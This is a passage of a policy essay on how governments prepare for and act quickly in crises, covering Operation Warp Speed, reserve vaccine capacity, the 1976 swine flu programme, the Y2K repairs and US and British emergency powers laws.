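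The NIH and Moderna had planned to test how fast they could get from a genetic sequence to a human trial, using Nipah, a deadly virus carried by bats. When the new coronavirus appeared, they worked on that instead. Chinese scientists published its sequence on 11 January 2020, and the first of 45 volunteers received Moderna's vaccine 65 days later, on 16 March, according to *Super-rapid race for saving lives by developing COVID-19 vaccines*.

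For the final trials of COVID-19 vaccines, the NIH needed clinics that could enrol tens of thousands of people. In July 2020 it combined four existing trial networks, including one that had tested HIV vaccines since 1999. That network had never produced a licensed HIV vaccine, but its staff knew how to run large vaccine trials.

### How much of the eleven months belonged to Operation Warp Speed

Public vaccination began 338 days after scientists published the coronavirus's genetic sequence. Operation Warp Speed started on day 125, so it covered at most the last 213 days.

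*The lessons of the war on COVID mustn't be forgotten* (Hoyt, 2023) calls the programme a stunning success but argues that crash programmes apply new science rather than generate it. *The COVID Emergency is Almost Over* (Robertson, 2023) similarly advises against copying the programme unless the fundamental research exists. It suggests a technology readiness level of at least 5 on a nine-point scale, where 5 means that the main components have worked together in realistic conditions.

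Beyond the time saved by earlier research and the companies' overlapping trials, Operation Warp Speed probably shortened vaccine development by a matter of months and made many more doses available. It is therefore misleading to say that the programme cut development from ten years to eleven months.

But extra doses mattered a great deal. It took roughly two years after the virus was detected to make enough vaccine for 70 percent of the world's people. Most of that time was spent expanding production after approval, according to *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023).

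### Reserve factories and empty shelves

The US government had tried to prepare for this problem in 2012, when HHS contracted with Emergent BioSolutions, a Maryland company, to keep a plant in Baltimore ready to make vaccines in a pandemic. In 2020 HHS reserved much of Emergent's capacity under an order worth $628 million, and the plant began making the active ingredients of both Janssen's and AstraZeneca's vaccines.

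An official reviewing the plant for Operation Warp Speed warned in June 2020 about poorly trained staff and weak quality control. In March 2021 it emerged that ingredients from AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated a batch of Janssen's, ruining up to 15 million doses. Production stopped in April for more than three months. Congressional investigators later concluded that nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine had been destroyed because of the plant's quality problems.

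The mask stockpile failed because officials released about 85 million N95 respirators, which filter out fine particles, during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. About 12 million remained in early 2020, while health officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require up to 3.5 billion.

Glennerster and colleagues explain that after a factory is built, technicians must still learn to get good yields in that particular plant, and regulators must approve each plant separately. The Baltimore plant had little experience of making vaccines on a large scale, so its staff had to learn during the emergency, whereas the HIV trial clinics had been learning for twenty years. Hoyt illustrates the need for practice with the example of an air force, which pays pilots to fly its fighter jets regularly instead of just keeping the jets in hangars.

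The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccines, is trying to apply this lesson to clinical trials. In October 2026 it announced up to $8.2 million for a network of trial sites in West Africa, according to allAfrica's *Strengthening Africa's Outbreak-Ready Evidence Generation Capabilities* (2026). The sites are meant to do routine research between outbreaks, which keeps their staff trained and their systems working.

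### What idle capacity is worth

Spare capacity costs money every year and may not be needed for decades. As a rough rule, it is worth holding if

yearly probability of a crisis × loss per month × months saved > yearly cost

Glennerster and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as Covid at about 1 percent, based on records of epidemics since 1600, adjusted for how often they have occurred recently. Their worldwide vaccine programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. At their 4 percent discount rate, the initial $60 billion is equivalent to $2.4 billion a year, for a total of $7.4 billion a year.

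They also cite an estimate that getting a large amount of Covid vaccine capacity three months earlier would have been worth $1.3 trillion, or about $433 billion a month. The expected yearly benefit is then:

0.01 × $433 billion × 3 = $13 billion

On these figures, the capacity would be worth keeping even if such a pandemic came only once in 175 years. By another cited estimate, a three-month gain is worth $3 trillion, which raises the yearly benefit to $30 billion.

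However, the rule assumes the capacity will work. If the factories have only a 50% chance of making the right vaccine safely, the $13 billion falls to $6.5 billion, less than the cost. So a badly run reserve plant can be a poor investment even when pandemic preparation is worthwhile. Spending a little more each year on trained staff and regular production may be worth more than a second idle building.

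The study's full model is more favourable to advance investment than this rough calculation. It covers a programme that could vaccinate 70 percent of the world within six months, less than half the time needed if investment starts only when a pandemic does. Even with vaccine failures and refusals included, the estimated net gain over waiting is more than $500 billion.

Countries may still wait for others to pay for factories, because a country that builds early competes less for scarce capacity during the pandemic, which helps countries that built nothing. Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the United States would gain $61 billion even if it acted alone, so the lack of an international agreement is a weak excuse for a rich country not to build.

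### Why readiness decays

At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the chance of another such pandemic during a four-year presidential term is about 4 percent. A president who cuts the reserve will see the savings in the next budget and will usually leave office before anyone needs the reserve. Factories also need customers, and *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world* warns that new vaccine plants in poorer countries may not survive if demand is limited.

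Capacity prepared in advance loses its staff before its buildings deteriorate. Under an agreement with HHS, the Defense Department ended its part in the vaccine programme by 31 December 2021. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) found that HHS had assessed its staffing needs but had no strategy for meeting them after losing defence officials with specialised skills. HHS disagreed at the time but later adopted a hiring plan and made temporary posts permanent, and GAO closed the recommendation as met. HHS was still reporting on this hiring in November 2024, nearly three years after the handover.

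In August 2025 HHS announced that it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections such as Covid and flu. The Covid vaccines did become less effective at preventing infection as the virus changed, but Kennedy's argument does not address the main reason to keep mRNA technology ready, which is that manufacturers can quickly redirect it to a new virus.

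### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026) concluded that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding fell in the 2024 fiscal year, and the United States, Britain, Germany and France made further cuts to international health and research in 2025. The United States closed both Project NextGen, its programme for better Covid vaccines, and a group of NIH centres developing antiviral drugs. The secretariat's mandate expires in March 2027.

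In September 2026, Ethiopia, Norway and Britain together pledged $240 million towards CEPI's next five-year plan, according to CEPI (2026). That is 0.4 percent of the $60 billion in Glennerster and colleagues' proposal. In *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026), Brown University Pandemic Center announced a joint report with CEPI and RAND Europe, a research institute, on how defence and health agencies could work together.

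An Ebola outbreak then tested the plan. On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of the Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine. Oxford University adapted the technology behind AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine and vaccinated the first volunteer on 24 July, according to New Vision's *First person vaccinated during trial of new Ebola jab* (2026). The team said it had gone from concept to clinic in eight weeks. The vaccine entered its efficacy trial on 30 November, allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026) reported.

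| | Moderna's Covid vaccine | Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Sequence published, 11 January 2020 | Outbreak declared, 15 May 2026 |
| First injection | Day 65 | Day 70 |
| Start of efficacy trial | Day 198 | Day 199 |
| First efficacy results | Day 310 | Expected in January 2027 |

The efficacy trial of Oxford's vaccine began more than three months after the hundredth day, 23 August. By early December more than 6,000 people had died in Congo. The comparison with Moderna is imperfect because the two timelines start from different events and the Congolese trial is in a remote region troubled by violence. Still, the timings suggest that most of the remaining delay comes after the first injection. Before the efficacy trial could include Oxford's vaccine, researchers had to collect early safety data, a World Health Organization panel had to review the data, and Congo's regulator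 had to approve the vaccine's use in the trial.

Production of the experimental Bundibugyo vaccine is going ahead before the trial result is known. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, has already bought 1.5 million doses in case the vaccine works, according to allAfrica's *Trial of Experimental Vaccine Against Deadly Bundibugyo Strain Begins*.

### Preparing for the wrong crisis

Sceptics object that governments prepare for the last crisis and are then surprised by a different one. The Ebola outbreak partly supports them. Health agencies had a licensed vaccine, Ervebo, and Gavi held 500,000 doses, but it was made for the Zaire strain of Ebola. Laboratory and animal tests suggest it gives some protection against the Bundibugyo strain, as WFTV's *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026) reported, but nobody knew whether it would protect people. A trial did not begin until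 late October, more than 160 days after the outbreak was declared. The trial can add further vaccines as they become available, according to Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo*. A standing trial of this kind, approved before the outbreak, could have started much sooner.

General-purpose preparation usually saves less time than a finished vaccine but is useful in more emergencies. Suppose a stockpiled vaccine would save six months but has a 10 percent chance of matching the next virus, while an adaptable production system would save only two months but has a 60 percent chance of being useful. On average, the stockpile would save 0.6 months and the production system 1.2, so the production system is better if both cost the same. If one virus is much more likely than the rest, stockpiling a vaccine against it can be better.

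Some of the most valuable preparation helps with a range of related problems. Graham's research on the coronavirus spike protein was useful against a new virus because related viruses have similar proteins. The Fed could reuse its 2008 lending programmes in 2020 because investors fled some of the same markets. Prewar aircraft orders gave American companies factories and experience that they later used to supply a different customer. Hoyt criticised Project NextGen for covering only Covid and wanted the United States to fund research on a range of dangerous viruses.

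General-purpose preparation can still fail. Masks work against many respiratory viruses, but that did not help once the stockpile had run down. Adaptable technology provides only a candidate vaccine, which may not work, so CEPI has backed five vaccines designed for Bundibugyo, using several technologies (CEPI, *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials*, 2026). Every HIV vaccine tested so far has failed, despite decades of research and a permanent network of trial clinics.

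## Whether fast action needs a shock and an agreed aim

Prepared research and factories save time only once somebody decides to use them. A common view is that governments make such decisions quickly only after a disaster, and only when everyone wants the same result. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Many people and organisations can block a change in policy.
2. They stand aside only when they can see serious harm.
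3. A few officials can direct many organisations only if all of them are working towards one measurable aim.
4. So fast action needs both visible harm and one measurable aim.

A shock is not necessary for fast action if any institution has acted fast before anyone could see serious harm, and it is not sufficient if some shocks led to little action.

### Policy windows and focusing events

The first premise is sound. Besides the formal vetoes Tsebelis described, there are what the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones call policy monopolies. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that these control how people define an issue and who has access to the decision, and can keep a policy unchanged for long periods.

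The second premise draws on the work of John Kingdon, who interviewed people involved in American health and transport policy. He described problems, possible solutions, and politics as three streams that flow more or less separately. A policy window opens when somebody can join a problem to an available solution while the political mood is favourable. A focusing event, such as a disaster, can open the window by forcing a problem to the top of the agenda. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, defines focusing events more narrowly, as rare and harmful events that affect a particular community and that officials and the public learn of at the same time.

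Neither Kingdon nor Birkland claims that visible harm is the only possible trigger. Kingdon thought a change in a statistic, such as the unemployment rate, could also open a policy window. Birkland stresses that a disaster does not guarantee policy change and may even bring out more opponents. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, finds that interest groups often organise after disasters and industrial accidents, some to widen the issue and others to contain it. Groups that want to contain it can stall until people start thinking about the cost of a remedy.

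Birkland calls disasters "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract. If a disaster counts as a focusing event only when the government responds, every response will seem to have followed one. Anyone testing the theory therefore has to identify the harm separately from the response. The theory is also mainly about why officials take up a problem, and less about how quickly they then deal with it.

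The cases so far give mixed support to the third premise, about the single aim. Operation Warp Speed had a target number of doses, but the wartime science agency had no single target. Roosevelt's 1940 aircraft target did little to help a commission that had no power.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, came down with flu, and one of them died after an overnight hike. On 12 February the CDC's laboratory reported swine flu in four of the cases, including the dead man's. Experts believed a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity. Investigators eventually counted 13 sick soldiers and estimated up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. By March they had found no spread between people anywhere else in the world.

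Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed the government's response to swine flu in 1976 from files and interviews, at the request of a later health secretary. The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most privately thought the chance of a pandemic was between 2 and 20 percent, but they did not discuss these estimates. Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and recommended vaccinating the whole country. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the president's budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

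The advisers had estimated the chance that the virus would spread, which was a separate question from how severe it would be. If the virus had a 2 percent chance of spreading and a 2 percent chance of being severe, the chance of a severe pandemic was 1 in 2,500. President Ford asked to hear from leading scientists himself. None of them objected to the plan when he met them on 24 March, and he announced it that afternoon.

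| Event | Date in 1976 | Days since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The CDC identifies the virus | 12 February | 0 |
| Ford announces the programme | 24 March | 41 |
| Ford signs the law that pays for it | 15 April | 63 |
| Ford signs a law on legal liability | 12 August | 182 |
| Vaccinations begin | 1 October | 232 |
| Officials suspend the programme | 16 December | 308 |

Within six weeks of the warning, the government therefore committed itself to vaccinating everyone, when the known harm was one dead soldier and a dozen sick ones. The claim that fast action needs a shock could be defended by counting the 1918 flu pandemic as the shock, since several of the officials had heard terrible stories about it from their parents. But if a disaster 58 years earlier counts, the claim explains very little, because officials can find some past disaster that resembles almost any danger.

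A real shock did matter later. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers against lawsuits, and the manufacturers left about 100 million doses in bulk instead of putting them into vials. Many members of Congress disliked a bill to protect drug and insurance companies from claims. Then, on 1 August, the press began to report deaths from a mysterious illness among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. Swine flu was a possible cause until the CDC ruled it out on 5 August. By then the bill had momentum, and Congress passed it the following week. Congress had approved the programme's $135 million within three weeks in April without any such scare, but paying for vaccine had far fewer opponents than protecting companies from lawsuits.

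The programme had a simple, measurable aim, but federal officials still did not control the people who had to carry it out. Some states vaccinated 80 percent of their adults and others no more than 10 percent. Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that much depended on whether local health officials believed in the threat, though they say only a detailed study could settle it. In eleven weeks the programme vaccinated more than 40 million civilians, which was twice the previous record for a flu season but less than a fifth of the population.

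In late November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis, after vaccination. More reports followed from Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. From early figures, vaccination appeared to make the illness eleven times more likely, though the risk was only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would mean about 380 cases and 20 deaths. On 16 December Sencer recommended stopping mass vaccination, and Ford agreed the same day. It never resumed, and there was no pandemic.

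### Two decisions treated as one

Sencer's memo gave President Ford about two weeks to decide, because manufacturers had to order the eggs in which they grow flu vaccine. That deadline applied only to making the vaccine, but Ford decided on production and vaccination together, which Neustadt and Fineberg consider a serious error. He could have ordered production in March and decided on vaccination in the summer or autumn, when he would have known whether the virus had reappeared.

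On 10 March, Russell Alexander, one of the CDC's advisers, asked at what point officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected storage because immunity takes two weeks to develop after an injection, and they feared that air travellers would carry the virus across the country before vaccination could catch up. Some state officials later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a second outbreak. That might have been too slow if the virus had spread like the flu of 1918.

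Whether vaccinating everyone in advance was worth the harm depended on the chance of a pandemic, which changed during the year. Suppose that vaccinating in advance, instead of waiting for a second outbreak, would save 20,000 more lives if a pandemic came. At the death rate officials estimated in the winter, vaccinating 200 million people would kill about 100. With a 10 percent chance of a pandemic, vaccinating in advance would save 2,000 lives on average. If months without a case reduced the chance to 0.2 percent, it would save only 40, fewer than the vaccine would kill. Officials did not know about the side effect in March, but they could have expected that a vaccine given to so many people might have one.

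Ford reconsidered the programme in July and asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed. Cooper replied, accurately, that a pandemic was still possible and that its probability was still unknown. The answer was no help to Ford, because most specialists thought the odds were falling every week and calling the probability "unknown" hid that decline.

GAO recommended in 1977 that the health department set points at which to re-evaluate programmes like this one. Neustadt and Fineberg think a scheduled review achieves little unless officials have first written down their assumptions. Here, those assumptions would have included one dose per person, willing insurers, capable local health departments, and the virus's likely spread and severity. Ideally, experts would attach a probability to each. Since doctors often refuse to do that, Neustadt and Fineberg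 suggest asking them what evidence would make them change course, when, and to what. Sencer could have named a trigger for vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. These steps would have caused little delay, because manufacturers could have started just as soon.

### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers could mistake 2000 for 1900. People feared that payrolls, power supplies and air traffic control would fail on 1 January 2000. Computer specialists had talked about the problem since the 1980s, but Congress did not hold its first hearing on it until 16 April 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*. President Clinton set up a coordinating council on 4 February 1998, 23 months before the deadline. Congress then voted $2.25 billion in emergency money, according to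 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Ten months before the deadline, the committee complained that national emergency planning was only beginning and that many company boards regarded the matter as purely technical.

The response was slow to start after the first warning, but it involved an enormous amount of work in the less than two years after Clinton's order. John Koskinen, who led the council, estimated that the world had spent $200 billion, half of it in the United States (Nextgov, *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says*, 1999). Other global estimates run as high as $500 billion.

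When 2000 arrived, computer faults delayed some Medicare payments, caused some credit card customers to be charged twice and impaired a spy satellite system, but none caused serious disruption. The economist John Quiggin had argued beforehand that most of the repairs were unnecessary, and *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) makes the case in detail. Italy's official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems, yet it had no more trouble than the United States. Many small businesses did nothing and were fine. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have fixed faults only as they appeared, except in a few systems that could not stop even briefly.

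The Senate committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) defends the spending. The committee admits it was surprised by how few problems occurred abroad, but suggests that countries that started late made many repairs in the last two months of 1999, learned from those that had started early, or temporarily set their clocks back. Stephen Horn, the congressman who led the House's inquiries, argued in Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) that company directors would never have allowed such spending if it had been unnecessary.

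Horn's argument is weak, because directors had reasons to overspend. Quiggin points out that a manager who argued for waiting would get little credit if nothing broke and heavy blame if something did. A manager who repaired everything was safe either way, since he could say the repairs had worked. The risk of lawsuits, especially in the United States, made caution even more attractive.

The two sides also judge the spending on evidence from different times. The Senate committee relies on evidence from 1998 and early 1999, when engineers expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into machinery to fail. By the last months of 1999, tests suggested a rate of 0.001 percent. Quiggin thinks the evidence against a large programme was decisive by the middle of that year. Both may be right, at least about machinery, if the checks were sensible at the start and excessive by the end. Repairs to the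 large, old systems that handled payrolls and accounts are easier to justify. Nobody has measured how much of the money was wasted, and Quiggin observes in *Y2K* that hardly anyone has changed their mind 25 years later.

Whether or not the Y2K repairs were worthwhile, companies and governments made them without waiting for a disaster, largely because the deadline was fixed. *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, in The Canberra Times, reports the Australian Treasury's observation that firms could plan because they knew exactly when the trouble would come. Opponents of a new law can often defeat it by delaying it, but nobody could delay the year 2000, and every month of argument left less time for repairs. The work also required little central direction, because each company owned its computers and would suffer if they failed.

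### Shocks that produced few lasting rules

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), the British think tank Chatham House compares three crises to learn what might follow a disaster caused by AI. It focuses mainly on whether a crisis leads to lasting rules, especially international ones.

| Crisis | Harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Bank failures and frozen credit in many countries | The Dodd-Frank Act, new international rules on bank capital, and the Financial Stability Board |
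| WannaCry, May 2017 | More than 200,000 computers infected within a day, at a cost of about $8 billion | Central handling of cyber emergencies in Britain, but very little internationally |
| Covid, from 2019 | More than 7 million recorded deaths | An international agreement that leaves important commitments vague or voluntary |

WannaCry was malicious software that locked a computer's files and demanded payment to release them. It disrupted more than a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. A security researcher stopped it the evening the attack began by buying an internet domain name. No international body had the authority to respond to the shock with new rules.

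Chatham House attributes the differences to four factors:

- framing, or whether people see the event as a shared crisis or as one organisation's failure
- authority, or whether people accept that a few officials may bypass the usual vetoes
- pathways, meaning laws, forums and emergency procedures that already exist
- incentives, or whether the main participants gain enough from a reform to keep it

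The comparison is good evidence that a shock is not sufficient. Covid killed millions of people across almost every country, yet governments did not agree on strong rules for the next pandemic. The explanation is less secure, because Chatham House gives a different list of reasons why the response to the financial crisis succeeded: equal harm to all the major economies, existing institutions, a clear understanding of the problem, and concentrated authority. A clear understanding differs from framing, since a government can frame an event persuasively and be wrong about its cause.

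The financial crisis also fits that second list poorly. Bankers disagreed about whether Lehman was solvent, and some central banks at first thought the crisis was mainly American and British. Covid arguably harmed the major economies more equally. Having an existing institution doesn't explain the difference between the two cases either, because the World Health Organization was decades old in 2020. Chatham House says the WHO lacked the power to enforce its advice, but the G20, the group of large economies that led the financial reforms, cannot compel its members either. Three cases are too few to show which of at least four factors mattered most.

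Chatham House calls Covid the kind of failure that governments must avoid. The Fed's lending programmes and the first vaccines would count among the greatest successes in this field if the measure were how fast institutions acted. National officials could take those steps with powers and money they already had or soon received, but an international agreement needed the consent of governments that were competing for vaccines and blaming one another for the outbreak.

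### What can take the place of a shock

Visible harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for fast action. In each of the fast decisions, the people whose consent was needed believed waiting would be worse than acting. A shock can persuade them of this, but so can a fixed deadline or a warning they trust. Even a distant shock can be enough, as the fall of France was for Roosevelt in June 1940.

A warning is more likely to prompt fast action when fewer people have to be convinced. A few CDC officials and scientists persuaded Ford to commit the government to vaccination, but the liability law needed a majority in Congress, which acted only when people were dying. A warning is therefore most likely to be enough on its own where an official who believes it already has the authority and money to act. But even a formal warning may fail to convince officials. Many governments did little for weeks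 after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency over Covid in January 2020.

This version of the claim could become as circular as the theory of focusing events if the only evidence that officials believed a warning is that they acted on it. For 1976, Sencer's memo and Mathews's letter are better evidence, because they show what both men believed before Ford decided.

The claim that fast action needs a single aim is also too strong. Officials have to agree on what each organisation should do next, but they can pursue many aims at once, as the wartime science agency did. A shared numerical target cannot replace authority over the people doing the work, or a reason for them to cooperate. County health departments in 1976 had a target but did not necessarily believe in the threat, whereas companies repairing their computers had their own businesses to protect.

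Officials who act on a warning risk responding to a danger that isn't real. This risk is smaller after a disaster, because the visible harm is evidence of the danger. The swine flu pandemic feared in 1976 never came, and much of the spending on the year 2000 computer problem was probably unnecessary. An institution that waits for proof will make fewer such mistakes, but it will act too late when a warning is right. Officials can reduce both risks by starting the slowest steps at once and delaying harmful or irreversible ones until they have better evidence.

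## Emergency laws and how long they last

Officials who take a warning seriously can act on it immediately only if they already have the legal power. In the United States, the president or a cabinet secretary can declare an emergency or make a formal finding to unlock powers that Congress wrote into law years earlier. These laws also determine how the powers end, and most make an emergency easier to start than to stop. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force in 2026.

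| Law | Who starts it | What it unlocks | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, 1950 | President, by finding that national defence requires it | Priority orders, allocation of materials, loans and purchases | Most of the law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it |
| National Emergencies Act, 1976 | President | Well over 100 powers in other laws | After a year, unless the president renews it |
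| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977 | President, by declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat | Freezing property and blocking transactions | With that emergency |
| Public Health Service Act, section 319 | Health secretary | Emergency funds and waivers of some rules | After 90 days, unless the secretary renews it |
| PREP Act, 2005 | Health secretary | Protection from lawsuits for makers and users of emergency medicines | On a date the secretary sets and can extend |

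### From the war powers acts to the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the First War Powers Act eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It let Roosevelt move functions between agencies and let departments sign war contracts without following the usual purchasing rules. This allowed Nelson to replace competitive bidding with negotiation in March 1942. The Second War Powers Act, passed that month, strengthened the government's powers to allocate materials and take over property. It also suspended the confidentiality of census records. Historians later found the Census Bureau had used this clause to give the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

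In September 1950, three months after North Korea invaded the South, Congress passed the Defense Production Act. Marine Corps University's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* describes it as modelled on the wartime acts. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of the act's seven original parts, called titles, expire in 1953. Those four had allowed the president to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer credit.

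Of the three titles that remain, Title I lets the government require a company to accept its order and fill it before others, as it did for vaccine supplies in 2020. Title I also lets the president allocate scarce materials. Title III lets the government finance new production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and advance purchase commitments. Title VII allows voluntary agreements under which companies can coordinate in ways that might otherwise break antitrust law, as The Conference Board notes.

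These powers are quick to invoke but can be slow to use. In June 2026 President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act's voluntary-agreement power for munitions makers because the war with Iran had exposed shortages. The official responsible had been trying to set up such an agreement since about the previous September, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Schadlow, writing for the Hudson Institute think tank, finds that the offices running the act are often understaffed and lack the expertise to judge many projects.

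The act's uses have also spread beyond weapons. Presidents have used it to speed up deliveries of baby formula, buy medical supplies and subsidise clean energy. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for it since fiscal 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The Defense Department requested another $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027.

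In 2026 the Trump administration used the Defense Production Act to offer up to $425 million for upgrading 13 coal-fired power plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that officials announced several of these awards alongside Republican candidates in contested races. The administration argues that energy supplies are essential to defence, and the act lets the president decide what is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow complains that presidents of both parties have used that wording to subsidise favoured industries.

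Congress included some limits. For example, purchases and subsidies to fill one industrial shortfall need an act of Congress if they exceed $50 million. But the president can waive many of these limits during a national emergency, which he can declare himself, or if he finds that waiting would severely harm national defence. In October 2026 he waived requirements for spending on oil production and refining, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026).

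A reform bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would allow priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This restriction would be weak because presidents can easily declare national emergencies. The bill's time limit might matter more. It would stop a president from controlling the general distribution of a civilian material for more than a year, or about 18 months if he reports to Congress that national defence requires it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

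### National emergencies

A Senate committee formed in 1973 found that the United States was still under four old national emergencies, as the journalist Becky Little recounts. Roosevelt had declared one of them over the bank runs of 1933. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and set rules for new ones. The president must publish each declaration and name the powers he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, which he can do every year just by publishing a notice.

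Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a majority vote of both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress could not overrule the executive without giving the president a chance to veto its decision. Since 1985, therefore, ending an emergency against the president's wishes has required a two-thirds vote in each house, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency going if everyone votes.

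In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to build a wall on the Mexican border after Congress had refused him the money he wanted. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) calls this the first emergency declared under the National Emergencies Act expressly to get around Congress in a policy dispute. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency and the Senate voted 59 to 41, but Trump vetoed the resolution, and the emergency continued until President Biden ended it in 2021.

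The number of emergencies in force grew from 31 in January 2019 (Fortune, 2019) to 38 in February 2021 (Federation of American Scientists, 2021), and later reached 48, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. Most of them only freeze the property of particular foreigners or restrict their finances, so these totals make the country sound more abnormal than it is. But presidents have begun declaring emergencies faster. They averaged about seven per four-year term from 1981 to January 2025 (The Spokesman-Review, 2025), while Goitein counts nine in the first eight months of Trump's second term.

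Most of these emergencies rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block transactions and "regulate" imports to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. In 2025 Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs.

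Importers had been paying some of these tariffs for about a year by then, so even a successful lawsuit can take a long time to bring relief. The ruling also left the underlying emergencies in force. Trump immediately announced a new global tariff under a 1974 trade law, which does mention import duties but caps them at 15 percent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

### Public health declarations and the liability shield

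The health secretary can declare a public health emergency for 90 days and renew it any number of times. The declaration releases emergency funds and relaxes some rules for hospitals and government health programmes. The public health emergency for Covid lasted from 31 January 2020 to 11 May 2023.

Congress passed the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act in 2005 to settle in advance the kind of liability dispute that delayed the swine flu vaccine in 1976. Once the health secretary issues a declaration, people generally cannot sue the companies that make and distribute the vaccines, drugs and tests it lists, or the people who administer them. The main exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. People seriously injured by a product can instead apply to a federal compensation fund, normally within a year.

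The liability shield removed one possible cause of delay in 2020, but it also took away injured people's chance to put their case to a jury. It has outlasted the emergency. The secretary originally set the Covid declaration to expire in October 2024, but in December 2024 the health department extended it to the end of 2029.

### Britain's thirty-day limit

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 grants broader powers for a much shorter time. In an emergency, ministers can make regulations that override almost any act of Parliament, though they cannot change the Human Rights Act, introduce conscription or ban strikes. They must believe the need is urgent and existing law is inadequate, and each measure must be proportionate. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers can then make new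 ones, which need the same approval.

No British government has ever used the emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, even during Covid. Ministers argued that the act was meant for emergencies that left no time to legislate. They imposed lockdowns under a 1984 public health law, which let them act first and get Parliament's approval within 28 days. For other measures they asked Parliament for a new law, the Coronavirus Act, which it passed in six days.

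The short limits may also have discouraged them. If so, a strict emergency law protects people only if the government has no easier law to use instead. But the Coronavirus Act had limits too. Its temporary powers would expire after two years, and the House of Commons could end them every six months. Most of those still in force expired in March 2022.

### The ratchet effect

The ratchet effect is the claim that government grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to its original size. The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known case for it in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the American government since the late nineteenth century. He argued that officials in a crisis prefer commands to taxes because commands hide the cost, so people tolerate more government than they would if they saw the full cost. For example, a government that conscripts soldiers at low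 pay avoids raising the money to hire them at market wages.

When the crisis ends, officials and businesses that benefit from the new programmes defend them. Court rulings that allowed the emergency measures become precedents for allowing later ones. Higgs thought the change in people's beliefs mattered most, because those who have lived under a wartime tax or control no longer find it extraordinary.

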